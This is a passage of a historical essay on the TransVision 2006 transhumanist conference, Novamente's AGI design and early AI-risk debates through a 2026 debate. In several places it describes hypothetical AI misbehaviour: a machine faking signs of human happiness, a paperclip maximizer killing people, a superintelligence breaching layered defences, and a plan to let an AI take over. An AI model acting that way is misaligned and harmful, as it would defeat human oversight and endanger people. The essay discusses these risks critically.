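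The right Campa invoked does not quite cover the loss of a European grant, since a scientist who loses one is still free to do the work with other money. He also needed to argue that these fields deserved public funds, perhaps on the democratic ground that taxpayers stand to benefit from the cures. His talk still made the most concrete political proposal in the abstracts, with a named law, an opponent and a job for the association.

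Anastasiya Gacheva, who ran a Moscow museum and library devoted to the philosopher Nikolai Fedorov (1829–1903), spoke about a much older tradition. Fedorov founded Russian cosmism, a movement that joined philosophy to science. He taught that humanity's common task was to defeat death and bring back the dead, and Gacheva stressed that he meant this as a project. Most English-language transhumanists looked forward to longer lives for people now living, but Fedorov thought the living also owed life to their ancestors.

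Two other speakers had a more modest interest in revival. Danila Medvedev had co-founded KrioRus, a Russian company offering cryonics, which means freezing people after death in the hope that later medicine can revive them. Anatoli Bogdan, an atmospheric scientist at the University of Helsinki, asked how to solve a technical problem in cryonics. Protective chemicals can let a watery solution turn solid without forming ice, but ice may still form when the solution warms up again.

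### Attending from Second Life

Prisco planned his session so that people who could not travel could take part through Second Life, an online virtual world where users moved around as animated figures, or avatars. Transhumanists had an island there, and he would show the Helsinki audience a live feed of the absent transhumanists' avatars on it. He also meant to review cultural, educational and political projects in Second Life and discuss whether people could do real work there.

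He had tried something similar seven weeks before. In *Building Technoprogress through the Multiverse*, Prisco (2006) reported on a presentation in Second Life on 30 June, at which Hughes described the plans of the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies. About 20 people joined the voice channel. Connecting everyone took half an hour and help from the software company's staff, who had to add some participants by telephone. Prisco was cheerful about this because the previous event had taken an hour. He thought the technical problems would be solved in time, and was interested in building communities across national borders, under the slogan "Avatars of the World, Unite!"

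For someone in Caracas or Lagos, attending as an avatar was far cheaper than flying to Helsinki. But it required a good computer and a fast connection, which in 2006 were much easier to get in Madrid than in either city. No figure survives for how many people attended the Helsinki session this way.

TransVision 2006's *Virtual Conference* (2006) offered simpler ways to follow the conference from a distance, with video streams, recordings, slides and a blog where anyone with a free account could post. The recordings were raw, unlabeled files, but they could reach people a live virtual session could not. The site also had a theme song by Charlie Kam that mixed Finnish classical and folk music.

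### Press coverage and participants' accounts

The organizers gave no attendance figure. They wrote that most participants considered the conference "wildly successful", but organizers tend to hear more from people who enjoyed an event.

The most substantial press report was *The modern make-over* (Smith, 2006), a Nature News interview with Bostrom. He discussed sleep, implants, inequality and Hughes's virtue engineering. He also suggested that drugs could keep up levels of hormones such as oxytocin and vasopressin, which help people bond, and that this might revive a fading marriage. Bioethicists, he said, had begun to take enhancement seriously over the previous five years, having earlier treated it as science fiction. The interview reached scientists who would not have read a transhumanist mailing list, but its account of the conference came entirely from one of the organizers.

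Other coverage focused on de Grey. Fight Aging!'s *Longevity Meme Newsletter, August 21 2006* (2006) linked to his slides and to a photograph of his appearance in the local media. An Italian television crew also came to film a documentary for the public channel RAI 3. According to Fight Aging!'s *TransVision 2006 Roundup* (2006), one participant wrote that the crew had interviewed him and expected a couple of million viewers.

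The participants quoted there were most struck by how much the speakers agreed that life extension was the most urgent issue. One described a long conversation with de Grey about why large drug companies had not taken up anti-ageing research. These comments came from the Immortality Institute's forum, where people would naturally notice such agreement. Before the conference, Fight Aging!'s own blogger had complained in *Register for TransVision2006* (2006) that the WTA spent too much effort on ethics, which he regarded as a way of slowing down medicine that could save lives. Afterwards he was kinder, saying that transhumanists did get some things done, though they spent much more time talking.

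### Chicago, Milan and Madrid

TransVision returned to the United States the following year. The Mormon Transhumanist Association's *TransVision 2007* (2007) announced a July meeting in Chicago with more than 30 speakers and entertainers, including the inventor Ray Kurzweil, de Grey and the actor William Shatner. The theme had widened from enhancing people to saving humanity, and the announcement mentioned clean water, energy and space as well as longevity. Dvorsky, who had been disheartened in Toronto, had a better time in Chicago. In *When Dvorsky met Minsky* (2007), he described working up the nerve to introduce himself to Marvin Minsky, a founder of AI research.

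TransVision was held in Milan on 22–24 October 2010. By then the WTA had become Humanity+, and Campa's group, the Italian Transhumanist Association, led the organizing of the conference. Prisco (2010) reported in *TransVision 2010* that 24 speakers had been confirmed by July, and he promised many options for taking part online, much as he had tried to do in Helsinki.

A later TransVision met at the Ateneo, a cultural institution in Madrid, where a journalist interviewed Vita-More, by then executive director of Humanity+, for Telos' *El fraccionamiento de la identidad será un riesgo psicológico en el futuro*. Asked whether new technologies would divide people who could afford them from people who could not, she called the worry a leftover from the previous century. She said that prices always fall and that the rich could be the guinea pigs in the meantime. Her examples, phones and computers,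 fit that claim, but it is harder to reconcile with Bostrom's point in 2006 about procedures that need a surgeon.

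## What was said about AI and superintelligence at the two conferences?

The official theme in Helsinki was human enhancement, but people connected with Novamente, a small American AI company, helped to run the conference. Ben Goertzel, a mathematician who had worked on AI since the late 1980s, had founded the company to develop and sell AGI. Its president, Bruce Klein, was a member of the international committee. The conference chair, Ari Heljakka, worked with them from Finland. According to his biography on the *Speakers* page, GenMind and Novamente were jointly developing software, based on Novamente's AI engine, to give robots a mind of sorts. It also describes him as at war with "cowardly attitudes" to science and technology, so he presumably did not think AI research was moving too fast.

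Harri Valpola, the other AI researcher among the speakers, ran a computational neuroscience group at Helsinki University of Technology. He had spent more than ten years at its research centre for neural networks, which are programs that learn by adjusting the connections between many simple units. Today's leading AI systems are neural networks, whereas Novamente mostly used other methods. Valpola's methods now look the most modern of any speaker's, but he may not have been working on AGI, since his biography does not mention it.

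### How Novamente was supposed to work

Goertzel wanted to combine several methods in one program. People have different kinds of memory, such as for facts, skills and events, and he thought an AI would need them too, all drawing on the same store of knowledge. He was still explaining this approach three years later at a conference covered by The New Atlantis (2009).

One component, Probabilistic Logic Networks, drew conclusions from uncertain information. It tracked both how probable a statement was and how much evidence there was for it. Suppose one robot has found its ball behind the sofa once in two tries, and another has found it there 50 times in 100. Both should put the probability at about a half, but the second robot has much more evidence for that estimate.

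Another component, MOSES, developed small computer programs by a kind of artificial evolution. It tried many variants, kept the ones that did a task best, and used a statistical model of them to choose the next variants.

Novamente would learn all this in AGISim, a simulated three-dimensional world where it controlled a body. Goertzel expected it to pass through four stages, loosely based on the psychologist Jean Piaget's account of how children develop: infantile, concrete, formal and reflexive. At the reflexive stage, people can think about the foundations of their own thought, and an AI could also rewrite its own mind.

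In 2006 Novamente was still an infant, as Goertzel said. *Advances in Artificial General Intelligence*, which he and the computer scientist Pei Wang edited after a workshop that May, includes an experiment in which researchers taught Novamente to play fetch. They rewarded it for partial successes and ran only its logic component and a simple program that looked for patterns in what it perceived. They wanted to show that logic could handle movement and perception as well as abstract problems. The experiment does support that, but fetch is a simple task. Another chapter describes how Novamente was meant to behave in a series of Easter egg hunts, which would require it to understand itself and other players, but the system was still unfinished.

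### Ten years to the Singularity

The organizers published no abstract for Goertzel's Helsinki talk. It may well have been "Ten Years to a Positive Singularity", a 2006 talk he recalled in 2009, adding that the Singularity would take ten years only if people really tried. The New Atlantis does not give the talk's location. Lifeboat Foundation's *Dr. Ben Goertzel* lists a 42-minute recording called "Ten Yrs to the Singularity?" beside recordings from the May workshop, so he could have given the talk there, or at both events.

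Goertzel made a similar case in another talk from about that time. One route to AGI is to copy the human brain, which means waiting for neuroscientists to map it. He thought computer scientists could finish much sooner by designing a mind directly, if somebody paid for a concerted effort, which nobody was doing. He proposed 2020 as a date, partly because "twenty, twenty" had a nice ring to it, and thought his own project might succeed within five years. He also predicted that one fairly moderate breakthrough would bring people rushing into the field.

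Nobody had built AGI by 2016, ten years after the talk, or by 2020. The forecast is hard to refute because it depended on really trying, and Goertzel never got the effort he wanted. In 2009 he was still appealing for money and C++ programmers. But he also told that audience he had seven years left, which counts the ten years from the talk, not from the start of a serious effort. He was more careful in his preface to the workshop book, where he admitted that it was hard to predict objectively how close AGI was.

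He was right that a breakthrough would attract many people to AI. Money and people poured into the field after OpenAI released ChatGPT in 2022. But the breakthrough came from large language models, neural networks that learn mainly from enormous amounts of text, rather than from a system like Novamente. Their success still supports his belief that engineers could make great progress without first mapping the brain.

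### AI in the Helsinki abstracts

Natasha Vita-More's abstract, "Wisdom through AGI and Macrosensing", has the most about AI. She asked whether technology could help people become wise, and took up a proposal by Peter Voss, an engineer at Adaptive AI. Voss expected everyone to have a personal AGI, or "oracle", as an adviser that would connect only loosely to the brain. Vita-More compared it to the Remembrance Agent, a program by Bradley Rhodes of the MIT Media Lab that suggested information relevant to what its user was reading or writing. The oracle would be far more advanced and would become a new emotional part of its owner.

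She then asked how to secure a cooperative relationship between the two. This is the closest any of the abstracts comes to AI alignment, the problem of getting an AI's goals to fit with human ones. She proposed building oracles that had many skills and could bond quickly with their owners. To bond, they would need very good senses, which she hoped to provide through "neural macrosensing", Robert Freitas's idea that tiny robots in the body could detect the signals from its sense organs.

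Robots listening to its owner's nerves might tell the oracle a great deal about what the owner was feeling, but they would give it no reason to care. Confidence tricksters also read people well without caring about them. Vita-More seems to have assumed that closeness would produce goodwill, as it often does between people.

Timo Airaksinen, a philosopher at the University of Helsinki, also planned to discuss emotions. He would argue that humans are machines, and that their emotions make them special more than their thoughts do. He did not mention AI, but his view implies that a machine that could only reason would lack what most makes humans special.

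Danila Medvedev expected human minds to merge with AIs gradually, starting from information technology that people already used. If that happened, there might never be a separate race of machines that could defeat humanity. But people would have to be able to keep up with the pace of the merger, and an intelligence explosion of the kind I. J. Good described would be too fast for them.

José Luis Cordeiro wrote that humanity would soon stop being the planet's only advanced sentient life form. He expected "posthuman incarnations" to supplement it, and he may have meant people who had redesigned themselves rather than machines, since most of his abstract is about such people. He called the destination "largely unknown" and the opportunities "almost limitless", but did not consider that the destination might be bad.

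None of the 15 abstracts treats AI as a possible catastrophe. The omission is most striking in William Sims Bainbridge's keynote, which lists many threats to civilization but not AI, even though he had just written a book that used AI techniques to study religious belief.

The published abstracts are too incomplete to show that nobody in Helsinki worried about AI. Six speakers had no published abstract, including Goertzel, Heljakka and Valpola, the three most likely to have discussed its dangers. Several of the other abstracts are only a few sentences long. The recordings that TransVision 2006 put online would be much better evidence, and the audience's questions could also be relevant.

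WTA members could also have read about the danger before the conference. On 6 June, ten weeks earlier, Eliezer Yudkowsky, of the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, copied the association's mailing list into an argument about his draft chapter on AI and existential risk. In that email, Yudkowsky (2006) explained why he had singled out Bill Hibbard for criticism. In 2001, Hibbard had suggested designing superintelligent machines to recognize and value expressions of human happiness, but such a machine might find ways to produce the expressions without the happiness.

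Nothing comparable survives from Caracas, where the one documented talk was on transhumanism and bioethics.

### Two meetings in May 2006

Bostrom had talked about AI as a danger three months before Helsinki, at the Singularity Summit at Stanford University on 13 May. The Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET) later published a transcript, *Bostrom talk on X-Risk and AI transcribed* (2007). He ranked risks by how many people they would affect, how badly, and how likely they were. An existential risk is one that could wipe out intelligent life from Earth or permanently ruin its prospects. Ageing did not qualify, because even if it killed everybody now alive, a later generation could still cure it.

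He divided existential disasters into four kinds:

| Kind | What happens | One of Bostrom's examples |
|---|---|---|
| Bang | Intelligent life dies out fairly suddenly | A badly programmed superintelligence |
| Crunch | Human life goes on but can never become posthuman | A misguided world government that stops technological progress |
| Shriek | People reach only a very narrow and limited kind of posthuman future | A flawed superintelligence |
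| Whimper | A posthuman civilization gradually loses nearly everything of value | Unwise self-modification |

AI was only one of the risks on a long list that also included pandemics, nuclear war and asteroids. Bostrom found a badly programmed superintelligence easiest to imagine if AI improved very rapidly, but he thought slower progress could be dangerous too. His example of a whimper is more relevant to the Helsinki theme. People might make a series of individually attractive changes to themselves and end up as something they would never have chosen. The rule of thumb he presented in Helsinki might not prevent this, because it applies to enhancements one at a time.

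Bostrom had once put the overall risk of existential disaster at 25%, and the astronomer Martin Rees had put it at 50% for the next hundred years. Bostrom admitted that such numbers were very subjective, and that people who think the risk is high are more likely to write books about it. He argued that even a 1% risk would deserve serious attention because so much was at stake. To explain why the risk got so little attention, he cited a survey about saving birds from oil ponds. On average, people would pay $80 to save 2,000 birds, $78 to save 20,000 and $88 to save 200,000. If people barely notice a hundredfold difference in the number of birds, they may not notice how much worse extinction is than an ordinary disaster.

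He was much less sure about what to do. He suggested more research, including on Friendly AI (Yudkowsky's term for advanced AI that acts for human benefit), and new communities of scholars and policy makers. He did not call for governments to regulate AI. Three days before the summit, Hibbard (2006) had complained in *The Singularity Summit and regulation of AI* that none of the speakers seemed likely to do so. Hibbard wanted regulation backed by a mass movement, like the environmental movement. He thought James Hughes was the obvious person to argue for it, but Hughes's talk in Helsinki was about virtue.

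About 40 researchers met near Washington on 20–21 May for the AGI workshop, according to the web page *Artificial General Intelligence*. Goertzel gave Klein most of the credit for making it happen. The workshop ended with panels on how soon AGI would arrive and how to make it responsible. *How Do We More Greatly Ensure Responsible AGI?* (Yudkowsky, Medina and colleagues, 2006) contains the discussion on responsibility, whose speakers included Heljakka and Hugo de Garis, a builder of artificial brains. Heljakka, who chaired the Helsinki conference, had therefore discussed the question in public that spring, but it hardly appears in the Helsinki abstracts.

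Some of these researchers disagreed widely in their other writing. De Garis published a book in 2005 predicting a terrible war over whether to build godlike machines. Hibbard wrote that Yudkowsky was very clear about the dangers of AI but had only contempt for regulation. According to Hibbard, Yudkowsky's institute meant to build a friendly AI first and let it take over the world before governments could react. Hibbard was an opponent, so Yudkowsky might have put this differently.

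Goertzel had a gentler picture. In an essay that IEET's *Good Ancestors... But Who Are Our Descendants?* quotes, he listed things he hoped future AGIs would value, including diversity, the creation of new patterns, and life, down to "trees and protozoa and bunnies". Human happiness and continued existence come sixth. He may not have meant the list as a ranking, but an AGI that weighed human survival against five other goods might sometimes decide the others mattered more.

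The blogger LaBlogga (2006), who followed the two meetings, complained in *Seminal Singularity and AGI events* that the thinkers worked alone, lacked a common vocabulary and preferred theory to action. LaBlogga was not worried about safety and proposed a technology roadmap, open-source projects and better marketing, all of which would presumably have made AGI arrive sooner.

### The 2026 debate

On 9 January 2026 Vita-More and Anders Sandberg, who had both spoken in Helsinki, joined Max More in an online debate against Yudkowsky. Voss, whose oracle Vita-More had described twenty years before, introduced them. Mindplex's *An extropian festival* (2026), an account by an openly pro-AI writer, mostly attributes the arguments against Yudkowsky to the other participants as a group, so it is hard to tell how far Sandberg agreed with them.

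Yudkowsky argued that if anyone builds superintelligence with present methods, everyone will die. Nobody understands how large language models produce their answers, so nobody can be sure what goals a much more powerful one would have. A machine whose goal was to make paperclips could kill people because it had a use for their atoms, even if it did not hate them. He now regards the Friendly AI project as a failure.

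Others replied that a real AGI might be a "white box" that reasons like a scientist, in ways people can inspect. Novamente's explicit logic was a step in that direction. But a chapter in the 2006 workshop book had already warned that the behaviour of a complex system can be practically impossible to work out from the rules for its parts. Reading each step of a machine's reasoning would help, but might not reveal what the machine would eventually do.

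Max More stressed the danger of not using AGI. Everyone alive is dying of ageing, he said, and AGI could help. This argument is strong for someone who cares mainly about people living now, since without a cure they will all die anyway. It is weaker for anyone who accepts Bostrom's distinction from 2006. If humanity waits, people whom AGI might have saved will die, but their descendants can try again, whereas extinction would leave nobody to try.

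Yudkowsky's opponents also preferred several imperfect layers of protection to a demand for perfect safety. They proposed a "technological immune system", with vaccines against biological attacks and "lawyer bots" against dangerous AI. These defences could work well against many ordinary failures, but a superintelligence might get through all the layers at once, and people would have to build them before they needed them.

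Vita-More pointed out that the four of them were good people who had known each other for decades, and "We're not aligned." The Mindplex writer agreed, and suggested that such misalignment could even drive progress. Among people it often does, partly because no one person is powerful enough to dispose of the rest, but a superintelligence might be powerful enough.

According to Hibbard, who had asked for a speaker in favour of regulation, Yudkowsky despised regulation in 2006. Yudkowsky now wanted a global treaty under which the United States and China would be prepared to bomb data centres in countries that broke the rules. He would count humanity's survival as a success, even if it took a conventional war.
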